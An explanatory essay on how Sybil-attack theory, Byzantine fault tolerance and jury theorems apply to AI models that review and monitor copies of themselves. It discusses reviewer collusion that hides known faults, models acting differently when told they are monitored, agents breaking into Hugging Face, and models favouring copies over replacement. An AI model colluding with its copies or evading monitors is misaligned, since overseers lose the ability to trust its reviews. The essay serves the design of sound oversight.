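# What Sybil-resistance research implies for AI systems that monitor and vouch for each other

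## AI systems that judge other AI systems, and the Sybil attack

AI companies use AI systems to check other AI systems. A language model may grade another model's answers, search the record of its actions for misconduct, or decide whether code it wrote is fit to use. Often the two are copies of the same model. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have studied a problem that looks similar, the Sybil attack, in which one party appears under many names and collects a vote, or a share of trust, for each of them. Their research is about people and computers on networks, and it includes proofs of when a group whose members vouch for one another can and cannot keep impostors out. The proofs start from a set of separate parties, and it is not obvious how many parties a model running in thousands of copies should count as.

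Suppose a company runs 20,000 instances, or running sessions, of one AI model. The instances are copies of each other because they share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. Half of them write code and half review it. Each writer submits three changes a day, and a change goes live once a reviewer approves it. That makes 30,000 changes a day, which is a realistic volume. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that changes in the main code repository of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September.

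A reviewer's approval is useful only to the extent that the reviewer would have refused a faulty change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten of the company's 30,000 daily changes still has a serious fault after the writer has checked its own work, so 3,000 faulty changes reach review each day. If a single reviewer misses one fault in five, 600 faulty changes go live each day. If the company uses five reviewers and each misses faults independently of the others, the chance that all five miss a given fault is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125, and about one faulty change a day gets through. But if all five miss the same fifth of the faults, 600 still get through, and the four extra reviews catch nothing. Because the writer is a copy of the same model as the reviewers, they may notice only the faults it has already noticed, in which case they will approve all 3,000.

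Real copies probably fall between these cases. A second session starts without the first one's working notes and may take a different path through the code. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports an internal Anthropic test on generating structured files, in which a separate grader with a written rubric raised Claude's success rate by up to 10 points. A second look can therefore help, though some of the gain comes from the information in the rubric.

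The arrangement is also common outside the AI companies. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. But 82% said developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand, so most of these organisations do not yet rely on the AI's approval alone.

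### Three designs for checking AI with AI

In the simplest design, one model monitors another. Researchers call this untrusted monitoring when the monitor is a capable model that might itself be misaligned, meaning it might pursue aims its developer did not intend. The monitor is often a copy of the model it watches. Developers accept the risk because a weaker model, though easier to trust, may not understand what the stronger one is doing.

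Anthropic uses copies in this way for ordinary quality control. Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Wang says a second agent reviews each change in a fresh context before anyone else looks at it. OpenAI monitors for misconduct as well as bugs. When it released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it extended its misalignment monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The overview does not name the monitoring model, so the monitor may or may not be a copy of Astra.

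Outside investigators face the same difficulty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and METR's small team used AI to read them, which cost roughly $400,000. Hall and Thompson (2026) write in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the investigators had no simple way to know whether their AI's account of the agents was true.

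A panel replaces the single judge with several and takes a vote. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) describes a system that Anthropic ran on nearly every code change. A team of agents searches for bugs in parallel, then checks each suspected bug to filter out false alarms. By October, according to Wang, verifier agents voted on each finding. Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, which is good evidence about the bugs the panel reports but not about the ones it misses. Voting on findings also cannot recover a bug that no agent reported.

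More now depends on that silence. In March a person still had to approve every change. By October a classifier, a program that sorts changes by risk, sent some changes to two people, some to one and some to nobody. The results so far look good. From June to September the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. But automated tests, staged releases and human approvals all worked on the same changes, so it is hard to tell how much the AI reviewers contributed. The share undone also leaves out changes whose faults nobody has noticed.

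The loosest design has no appointed judge. Agents with different owners rate or certify each other, and a newcomer uses the accumulated ratings to decide whom to deal with. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, call this mechanism a reputation system. It depends on lasting identities, because an agent can otherwise escape its bad ratings by returning under a new identity. ERC-8004, a standard for registries on the Ethereum blockchain that hold agents' identities and their clients' ratings of them, is a current attempt at such a system. This work is still at an early stage. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few people were deliberately connecting agents to each other, even inside a single organisation.

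### Entities, identities and vouching

The vocabulary for this topic comes from research on computer networks. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) distinguishes an entity, the party that really exists and acts, from an identity, a name or account under which it appears. People usually confuse the two. The paper is about peer-to-peer systems, in which users' computers serve each other without a central server. Such a system may store a file on several machines so that one bad machine cannot destroy it. This protection fails if the several machines are actually one machine with several names.

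A neighbourhood tool library illustrates the terms. Members borrow drills and ladders, and a newcomer can join by e-mail once two members vouch for the application, meaning they tell the library it can accept this person. Ana and Ben founded the library and have known each other for years. They are the trusted seed, the identities that everyone assumes to be honest at the start and from which all other trust is derived. A trust graph shows every account as a point and every act of vouching as a line between two points.

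Now Ana and Ben vouch for Dan, who seems pleasant, and a month later for Erin, whom they know only from some friendly messages. Erin is Dan with another e-mail address. She is a Sybil, an extra identity presented by an entity that already has one. The rule of two vouchers no longer protects the library, because Dan can use his two accounts to admit a third, and then a hundredth, and outvote the founders on what the library buys. Ana and Ben acted honestly, but they made two mistakes by vouching for Dan's accounts. The lines they drew to those accounts, which the literature calls attack edges, allowed Dan to add all the others.

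Douceur proved that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible unless participants have equal resources and coordinate closely. No large system meets these conditions.

In the company with 20,000 instances, the trusted seed might be a few human engineers whose reviews the company accepts without further checks. A reviewer instance that approves a change vouches for the writer's work. Douceur's identities vouch for other identities, so applying the idea to code is an inference, but in both cases someone who hasn't looked relies on someone who is supposed to have looked. Counting the entities is harder, because the reviewers have 10,000 names but the definitions don't settle whether 10,000 copies of one model are 10,000 entities or one.

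### One wrong verdict, three possible causes

Suppose a writer submits a change to the company's payment code that counts a customer's refund twice when the payment provider is slow to respond. Five reviewer accounts examine the change, and the log records that all five approved it. Reid and colleagues' glossary has separate entries for three failures that could explain this result, and it matters a good deal which one the company has.

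One party may control all five accounts. For example, an intruder might register four extra reviewers and approve its own change from all five accounts. This is a Sybil attack, in which one decision is logged as five approvals. The remedy is to limit each entity to one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the problem completely, but adds that in practice somebody has to certify identities by hand or in person, and find and cancel stolen ones. That should be manageable for the company, because it starts every instance itself and can keep a register. In an open network of agents with unknown owners, nobody can keep such a register.

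A perfect register would not help if the five accounts belong to five separate reviewers that each detected the double refund and approved the change anyway. To catch this kind of collusion, the company needs a way to identify reviewers that hide faults they have detected. It can run unannounced spot checks, comparing a reviewer's verdict with an answer the company already trusts. It can also use what Reid and colleagues call a honeypot evaluation, which shows a reviewer the same material under different stated conditions, such as with and without a notice that someone is monitoring, to see whether the verdict changes. This evaluation would miss a reviewer that covers for the others under every condition.

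The remaining possibility is correlated error, in which five distinct reviewers all honestly missed the bug because they are alike and share a blind spot. The register is in order, and the honeypot finds nothing because an honest reviewer gives the same wrong verdict whether or not it is told about monitoring. A spot check would show that the approval was wrong, as it would in the other two cases. But a company that mistook this for collusion and replaced the five reviewers with five fresh copies would get the same approval again.

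The double refund is a real bug. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, by a programmer who blogs as paddo (2026), lists it among the faults that Claude passed in review and other companies' models then caught. OpenAI's Codex and xAI's Grok each found it separately. In 29 of the 51 cases where a second company's model reviewed a change after Claude, it found at least one serious bug. Paddo admits that these figures are rough. Some of the code changed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were new rather than missed by Claude, and a single large change accounts for 12 of the 29 cases. Repeated runs on the same task give cleaner evidence. One Claude model failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time.

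The remedy for correlated error is a checker that makes different mistakes, and it need not be an AI model. Osmani recommends property tests, in which a programmer writes down a statement that must always hold and a software library generates thousands of inputs to find a counterexample. For the payment code, the statement could be "Refunds never exceed the original payment", and a test that simulated slow answers from the provider would have a good chance of finding a counterexample. The library generates inputs without assessing which are likely to matter, so it does not inherit the code writer's assumptions about them.

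For work that nobody can test so mechanically, the obvious step is to buy the reviewer from another company, but it is unclear how much this helps. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Part of that correlation comes from the task itself. If two sensible forecasters both give an unlikely event a 10% chance and it happens, both will be far off, but that doesn't mean they share a defect.

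*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both get wrong, a measure less open to this objection. It finds that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture agree more in their mistakes, which supports buying a reviewer from a different developer. But more accurate models also agree more in their mistakes, so the best available reviewers may add the least to each other's reviews.

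The company also cannot find such errors by comparing its reviewers' answers. If two reviewers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. But as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, when models consistently make the same error, there is no contradiction to detect.

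## When do two AI instances count as two?

The company in the example has 10,000 reviewer accounts, but it can't tell from their answers alone how many separate judges it has. Similarly, Douceur asked what would convince one computer on a network that two others are separate. The paper gives four short proofs, all discouraging. They rest on an idea of an entity that fits computers better than copies of a model.

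### Douceur's model and four lemmas

In the model, every entity connects to a shared communication cloud. A message sent into the cloud reaches everyone else within a fixed time, but the receiver cannot see which connection it came from. Correct entities follow the rules and present one identity each, while faulty entities may do anything their resources allow. All entities can use public-key cryptography, in which a party signs messages with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Nobody can block messages or flood the network, so conditions are easier for honest parties than on the internet, and a defence that fails in the model is unlikely to work on the internet.

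Without an authority it trusts, a correct entity can decide which identities to accept by testing newcomers itself or by letting identities it has already accepted vouch for others. A direct test must be a task that a single entity could not manage while posing as two. Douceur suggests requiring newcomers to solve puzzles that take a lot of computation, store large files, or reply within a very short time.

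Lemma 1 shows that an entity with r times the resources of the weakest honest member can present r identities, rounded down. The test must be easy enough for that member to pass, so the stronger entity can pass it many times. A computer 50 times as powerful as the weakest member's can present 50 identities.

Under Lemma 2, a single faulty entity can present any number of identities if the tests don't all happen at once. It passes as one identity, frees the resources it used, and reuses them to pass as the next. Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can keep the disk full by repeatedly asking for new excerpts of the stored data, though this also fills honest members' disks with test data.

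By Lemma 3, if q vouchers are enough to admit a newcomer, q dishonest entities can admit as many false identities as they like by vouching for them. A group of m attackers, even if m is less than q, can do the same if its combined resources equal those of q + m of the weakest members. By Lemma 1, each attacker can turn its resources into identities. Each loses less than one identity to rounding down, so the group still has at least q identities, which can then vouch for any number of others. In the tool library, q was two, so Dan was able to take it over with his two accounts.

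In Lemma 4, all the vouchers are honest and the attacker is no more capable than the weakest member. The |C| correct entities run their tests at different times, so the attacker can divide them into groups of q and present a different identity to each group in turn. Each group tests its newcomer properly and vouches for it, which gives the attacker |C|/q accepted identities. With 1,000 correct entities and q = 5, that is 200.

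A system tolerates fewer bad entities when each one holds several identities. If it tolerates a fraction f of bad identities, and each bad entity holds g identities, it tolerates only a fraction of about f/g bad entities. For example, a system of 1,000 entities that works as long as no more than a third of its identities are bad can tolerate 333 bad entities with one identity each, but only about 33 with ten each. The exact limit in the second case is 47, because the extra identities also increase the total, so the f/g estimate is conservative.

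### Four things "the same AI" can mean

Douceur's tests count resources. Two copies of a model on two machines would pass as two entities, and rightly, because together they can do twice the work. That is the right count for storing a file, but the wrong one for code review if both copies overlook the same bug. (Douceur did not discuss AI models, so this application is an inference.)

Counting language models by the machines they run on doesn't work well. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that a provider may process one turn of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip handles several conversations in parallel. They favour counting the model as it runs in one conversation, which is close to what "instance" means here, though they allow that there may be no single right answer. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large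 language models*, propose four levels at which to count. It seems more useful to ask what the count is for than to look for one correct way to count.

Two instances may be the same in any of these senses:

- They have the same weights.
- They share a training lineage, because one model descends from the other or both descend from a common ancestor.
- They have the same operator, the person or organisation that runs them and answers for them.
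- They have the same goal, so that either one's success serves both.

The senses come apart in hard cases:

| Case | Weights | Lineage | Operator | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies with opposed instructions | same | same | same or different | different on the task, perhaps the same underneath |
| A model and a second model distilled from it | different | shared | same or different | unknown |
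| One model with two long memories | same | same | same or different | may drift apart |
| Two companies' models trained on similar data | different | separate, unless one secretly learned from the other | different | unknown |

When the company counts votes, it wants to know whether two reviewers miss the same faults. Shared weights are the strongest warning that they do, but memory also matters. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to the memory of a conversation, which would make one model with two long memories two entities. A reviewer that has spent a month on the payment provider's logs may remember that the provider is sometimes slow and catch the double refund, while a copy that has spent the month working on the website may miss it.

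But if both instances' memories contain the same mistaken note that the provider always answers at once, their two approvals rest on one piece of evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) distinguishes the number of reports from the number of independent roots of evidence. In its simulation, a method that treated every report as independent got rapidly worse as more reports came from a single root. The simulation builds in that dependence, so it shows how large the error can get but not how large it is among real agents.

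A model with different weights is not necessarily an independent judge either. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs and can pick up traits that nobody can see in them. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave teacher models a preference for a particular animal, had them write number sequences, and trained students on the numbers. When teacher and student began as the same small model from the Pythia family, the student had a stronger preference than any control in 97% of runs, and the median rise in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, the figures fell to 19% of runs and 0.8 points.

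So lineage matters, especially when the relation is close. But these models are tiny by current standards, and the experiment tested a fondness for bears rather than a blind spot about refunds. It is reasonable to guess that a distilled reviewer inherits its teacher's blind spots, but this experiment does not test that. Models from different companies also share mistakes without any known common ancestor, so separate lineage does not guarantee independent votes.

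Accountability depends on the operator. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user in 2030 who asks an AI agent to speed up the home internet. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and one of them uses a defence contractor's network without permission. Whether the agent and its copies count as one or eighteen makes no difference to finding the person legally responsible. That requires what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, a link from each action to a human who answers for it. By this measure, all 20,000 instances in the example company count as one.

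They argue that thin identity is not enough, because owners can neither predict everything their agents will do nor watch all of it. The law would then have to give the agents themselves a reason to behave, which requires thick identity, the grouping of AI instances by shared goals. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is content whenever either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did. An effective law treats them as two people in the first case and as one in the second.

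The same reasoning applies to collusion between AI reviewers, although this is an inference, since Arbel and colleagues write about liability. Withdrawing a reviewer that approved a known fault will deter nothing if its copies keep pursuing the same goal. The company also can't rule out a shared goal just by giving two copies opposed instructions, such as telling the writer to get the refund change released and the reviewer to look for reasons to reject it. Instructions from the provider and the user are only two of the six sources of an agent's goals that Arbel and colleagues list. The others include its training data and the rewards it received in training.

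Shared weights do not imply a shared goal, however. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five openly available models about another deployment with the same weights, context, objective and preferences, and asked each model whether that deployment was itself. Fewer than 1% of answers were yes. The models were also slightly less willing to be replaced by an identical copy (47%) than by an unrelated model (58%), which suggests that they did not favour their copies.

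A little training changed this. Hao and Ho trained the models on 1,200 short questions and answers stating that a model is its weights, without saying what the model should want or do. Afterwards, 70% of answers identified the copy as the model itself. Approval of replacement by a copy rose to 74%, and approval of replacement by an unrelated model fell to 18%. These are choices in written scenarios, and a model that regards a copy as itself might still report the copy's bugs. But a developer could unintentionally give its reviewers a common identity, which could change how many separate parties they count as when assessing the risk of collusion, even if their weights barely change.

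Sharing a developer is an even weaker sign that two models share a disposition. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Anthropic's models cooperated in 69% to 72% of rounds, while Google's cooperated in 8% to 57%.

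### Who can count the instances

Douceur's lemmas apply where identities come from outside and no trusted authority certifies them. A laboratory that runs its own instances is such an authority, and it can give each one a single identifier and refuse a second vote from the same session. Reid and colleagues use the term "singular governance" for this arrangement, in which one organisation governs every agent in the system. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes an existing tool for this called workload identity, in which an authority inside the organisation checks a running process and issues it a short-lived certificate. These certificates can distinguish thousands of simultaneous sessions with identical weights and instructions.

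Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. An organisation whose agents share a key is in a position to count them but lacks the records to do so.

Suppose the example company keeps a perfect register of its 10,000 reviewers and can cope as long as fewer than a third of them are bad. If one reviewer reads a malicious file and starts approving everything, the company is safe because only one reviewer in 10,000 is bad. If the fault is in the weights, every reviewer may have it. In that case, one faulty entity, in Douceur's terms, holds all 10,000 identities, and no voting threshold helps. Treating a set of weights as one entity is an inference, since Douceur's entities are computers that fail separately, but it seems to be the right way to count for this kind of fault.

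The register is still worth having because it keeps intruders out and can record each reviewer's weights, its operator and the earlier model it came from. The laboratory can use this record to choose a more varied panel, but it has no comparable record of the models' goals.

The operator of an open marketplace, where outsiders bring their own agents, starts with none of this knowledge and so faces Douceur's problem in full. Resource tests would work even less well than in 2002, because one participant may own a data centre and another a phone, and under Lemma 1 the data centre can present as many identities as its resources can support. Arbel and colleagues estimate that starting a new AI instance is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a company.

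Reid and colleagues use the term federated governance for the case between these extremes, where several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. If the members know each other, the platform can give each organisation one vote, however many agents it brings. Counting operators solves the Sybil problem, but two organisations may still have bought the same model.

### What IDs, attestation and fingerprints establish

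Much of the work on agent identity in 2025 and 2026 starts from signatures. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) gives each agent a pair of keys and identifies it by a hash of the public key, a short code computed from that key. Douceur described this form of identifier in 2002. It shows that two messages came from the holder of the same key. It also prevents impersonation, because an attacker without the private key cannot forge the signature (*Who is the 'I' in AI?*, 2026), but anyone can quickly generate another pair of keys.

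The gap is easy to miss in a formal definition. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, defines uniqueness as the requirement that two distinct agents never share an identifier:

aᵢ ≠ aⱼ ⟹ idᵢ ≠ idⱼ

Resistance to Sybil attacks needs the converse, that two distinct identifiers never belong to one agent:

idᵢ ≠ idⱼ ⟹ aᵢ ≠ aⱼ

A system can satisfy the first condition even if one agent holds a thousand identifiers. The survey lists the lack of a Sybil-resistant agent ID as a gap.

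A registry can close the gap by acting as Douceur's authority. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a global registry signs a card for each agent that ties the agent's key to its developer, its code and the environment it runs in. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) requires a verified legal entity behind every agent, which makes false identities expensive and gives victims someone to pursue. That handles accountability reasonably well. It limits votes only if the platform counts owners instead of agents, and even then a determined owner can gain votes by setting up subsidiaries.

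Registration also goes out of date. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent's code can change after it registers, and proposes linking the responsible user, the code and the identity held accountable. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that without some such check, an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model.

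Hardware attestation is meant to show what software is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes how a protected area of a chip runs a program and produces a proof, which a remote party can check, that it is the expected program. If the chip also measures the model's weights, a marketplace could see that forty agents with forty owners all run the same model, and treat their approvals with suspicion. This use is an inference, but signatures alone could not show that the agents share a model.

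This works only if the chip measures the weights, and *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) says that not all deployments do so. The marketplace must also trust the chip's maker. *Toward Web 4.0* describes an alternative that doesn't require that trust, a mathematical proof that a given model produced a given output. However, the most capable system it found needed about 15 minutes for a single full pass through a small model with 13 billion parameters. Even flawless attestation detects only exact copies. If an owner retrains a model very slightly, its weights change, but it will probably review in much the same way.

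Fingerprinting tests for that kind of relationship. A model's developer keeps a secret list of questions to which the model gives unusual answers, then asks a suspect model the same questions and compares the answers. The method works against careless copying, but the host of a Sybil reviewer has good reason to evade it. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that a hostile host could evade all ten recent schemes they examined while keeping the model useful.

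Distillation is harder to trace because the student has its own weights. According to *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), methods for detecting it often rely on a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the teacher's owner put into the teacher's outputs beforehand. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) reports reliable detection with an improved watermark. A marketplace would still need help from every developer whose model might be the teacher, and a negative result would rule out only the teachers it tested for.

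Two companies' models that learned from similar data could pass all of these checks. They would have different keys, owners and weights, and no fingerprint in common, but both might approve the double refund. To find out, someone has to give both models changes with known faults and record which faults each model misses.

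## Panels of AI judges and votes that are not independent

A company that knows which faults each reviewer misses can work out how much another reviewer would add. Most people expect a panel to beat a single judge, and under certain assumptions this can be proved.

### Why voting should help

Suppose that the company puts five reviewers on each change and lets any one of them block it. If each reviewer misses one faulty change in five, independently of the others, almost no faulty changes get through. But if each also wrongly rejects one sound change in ten, again independently, the panel will block 41% of sound changes. Requiring a majority vote to block a change cuts that to less than 1%, but it lets through about 6% of the faulty changes, or 174 of the 3,000 that reach review each day.

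These figures come from the formula for a majority vote. If n voters (an odd number) are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than n/2,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j voters out of n. With p = 0.8, one voter is right 80% of the time, a majority of five 94.2%, and a majority of nine 98.0%. The Marquis de Condorcet published the underlying result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. If every voter is more likely right than wrong and the votes are independent, P rises towards 1 as the group grows. If every voter is more likely wrong than right, P falls towards 0.

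The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists the theorems' conditions as a question with two answers, a majority vote, and premises about the voters' competence and independence. The formula multiplies the voters' probabilities together, which is correct only if the voters are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake is no evidence about whether the next voter will make it too. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) write that real voters notoriously violate the independence premise. They prove that, under weaker premises, large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

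### The 3f + 1 rule

Computer scientists have a different rule for groups in which some members may misbehave in any way. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some may be traitors. If a general can misreport what another said, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal. A group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f traitors.

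Lecture notes from Imperial College London show why three generals cannot withstand one traitor. A commander tells a lieutenant to attack, and the other lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat". Either the other lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. With a fourth general, the lieutenant has another report to compare and can follow the majority.

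The traitors may conspire, so this rule doesn't need independent votes. But someone must know in advance that no more than f members will fail, which is plausible only if they fail separately. The company's 10,000 reviewers could withstand 3,333 faulty ones, but not a flaw in the weights they all share. The rule also guarantees only that the loyal members agree, and not that they are right. Four reviewers that honestly overlook the double refund will follow the procedure perfectly and agree to approve it. (Lamport and colleagues wrote about computers, so applying the rule to AI reviewers is an inference.)

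### How many votes a panel is worth

Between full independence and identical errors, it is possible to calculate how much a panel's extra votes are worth. Score each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and suppose all k judges have the same error rate. Let s² be the variance of a single vote and r the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the panel's average score combines k variances of size s² with k(k − 1) covariances of size rs², all divided by k²:

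variance of the average = (s²/k)(1 + (k − 1)r)

If m judges were independent, the variance of their average would be s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The statistician Leslie Kish used this formula in 1965 for surveys whose respondents resemble one another. Nine judges are worth nine independent votes if r is 0 and only one if r is 1. If r is 0.391, they are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. As the panel grows, m approaches 1/r, which here is about 2.6, so a panel of any size with this correlation is worth fewer than three independent judges.

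If two judges each err on 32% of items and their errors have a correlation of 0.391, then when one errs, the other also errs 59% of the time.

The effective number of votes describes how much the panel's average varies, so putting 2.18 voters into Condorcet's formula would not give the panel's accuracy. It also accounts only for correlation between pairs of judges, so two panels with the same r can differ in how often all their members fail together. That is what matters most to a company that relies on unanimous approval.

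### Nine judges, two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the value 0.391 by testing nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets, three of which test language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three datasets, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. In the fourth dataset, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two responses to a user.

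| Dataset | Mean correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

For the predictions in the last column, Kohli recorded how often each judge mistook one label for another, separately for easy, medium and hard items, then simulated judges that made mistakes at those rates, but independently. Separating the items by difficulty matters because any set of judges will fail together more often on hard items. On MNLI, however, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap between the prediction and the result, or 13.5% with ten levels of difficulty instead of three.

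All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and they were right on 90.9% of them. Under the jury theorem, independent judges of the same quality would have been right on about 99.99%. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the panel slightly more accurate.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. Dawid–Skene, a standard method that estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone, scored 70.7% on MNLI, worse than a plain majority. Weighting the judges by their known accuracy gave 72.2%. Across the four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap. A third method, which also used the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI.

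The comparison with the best single judge is a little unfair to panels, because nobody can identify the best judge without trusted answers. The average judge was right on about 68% of the MNLI items, so a company that picked one judge at random would usually have done worse than the panel.

There are other reasons for caution. Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. Ambiguity doesn't explain everything, since the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Several of the judges, including GPT-4o, are old by the standards of late 2026, and Kohli warns that the correlation may differ in code review.

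### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer, which Kohli's correlation does not capture because it records only whether both judges are wrong. Among 71 models on a multiple-choice test, two models that both erred picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on a harder test, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

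The same study used some of the models as judges, counting another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Each judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted any wrong answer that it would also have given. The effect was larger for models from the judge's own developer. Judges also underrated more accurate models because they marked some right answers wrong. These errors can occur even if a judge does not favour models related to it. The company should expect a reviewer to overrate code written by a copy of itself, because the two would tend to make the same mistakes, although this is an inference from multiple-choice tests to code.

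### Stronger models

Newer models have not removed the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges from ten developers, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on Kohli's three language-inference datasets. By the same formula, the panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes, no more than Kohli's panel of nine, even though most of the 32 judges were newer.

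Li and colleagues also asked how many randomly chosen people would reproduce the full spread of human answers as closely as the panel of 32 judges did, and found that it would take between 2.3 and 3.8. The panel's effective size depends on what one wants from it, but it is far below 32 either way.

Results from other tasks are similar, though whether voting helps varies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reliably select it. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tried every panel of three from pools of 20 to 30 models. The majority vote beat the panel's best member in 10% of the panels on one benchmark, 5% on another and 0.6% on a third.

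A panel sometimes does better than its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Together they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every one of them. Even 2.6 independent votes provide more information than one, and the weaker members do little damage if all the members are about equally good.

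### Copies of one model

The measurements so far are mostly about panels of different models. The company's reviewers are copies, and for them the numbers are worse.

It may seem odd that copies are correlated at all, since they don't communicate and each run involves some chance. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, explain it as follows. Running one model twice on a question is like tossing the same weighted coin twice. The two tosses are independent, but each question has its own coin. If a model is always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the rest, two copies have an error correlation of exactly 1. In general, if pᵢ is the chance of a right answer on question i and p̄ is the average of these chances,

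r = variance of pᵢ / (p̄(1 − p̄))

In their experiments with 13 openly available models, r averaged 0.78 when the copies answered separately. After the copies had seen each other's answers and revised their own, a team of 30 copies was equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent votes, depending on the model.

So a larger panel of copies converges on the answer that the model gives most often, whether or not it is right. Suppose that a reviewer notices the double refund in 30% of runs. A majority of five copies will catch it 16% of the time, and a majority of 25 will catch it less than 2% of the time. But at least one of the five will notice it 83% of the time. With copies, it therefore makes more sense to investigate every reported bug than to take a vote. Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same pattern on school mathematics problems. A single copy was right 34% of the time, and at least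 one of 30 copies was right 54% of the time, but going from two copies to 30 improved the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To benefit from the one copy that is right, the company needs a way to recognise it, such as a software test that reproduces the bug.

These were small models, and most had to answer before they reasoned. The two that reasoned first had a lower correlation, averaging 0.66, and their votes improved by 7.2 and 2.8 points when the number of copies went from one to 30. Current frontier models also reason before they answer, so copies of them may gain more from voting than the average in this study suggests.

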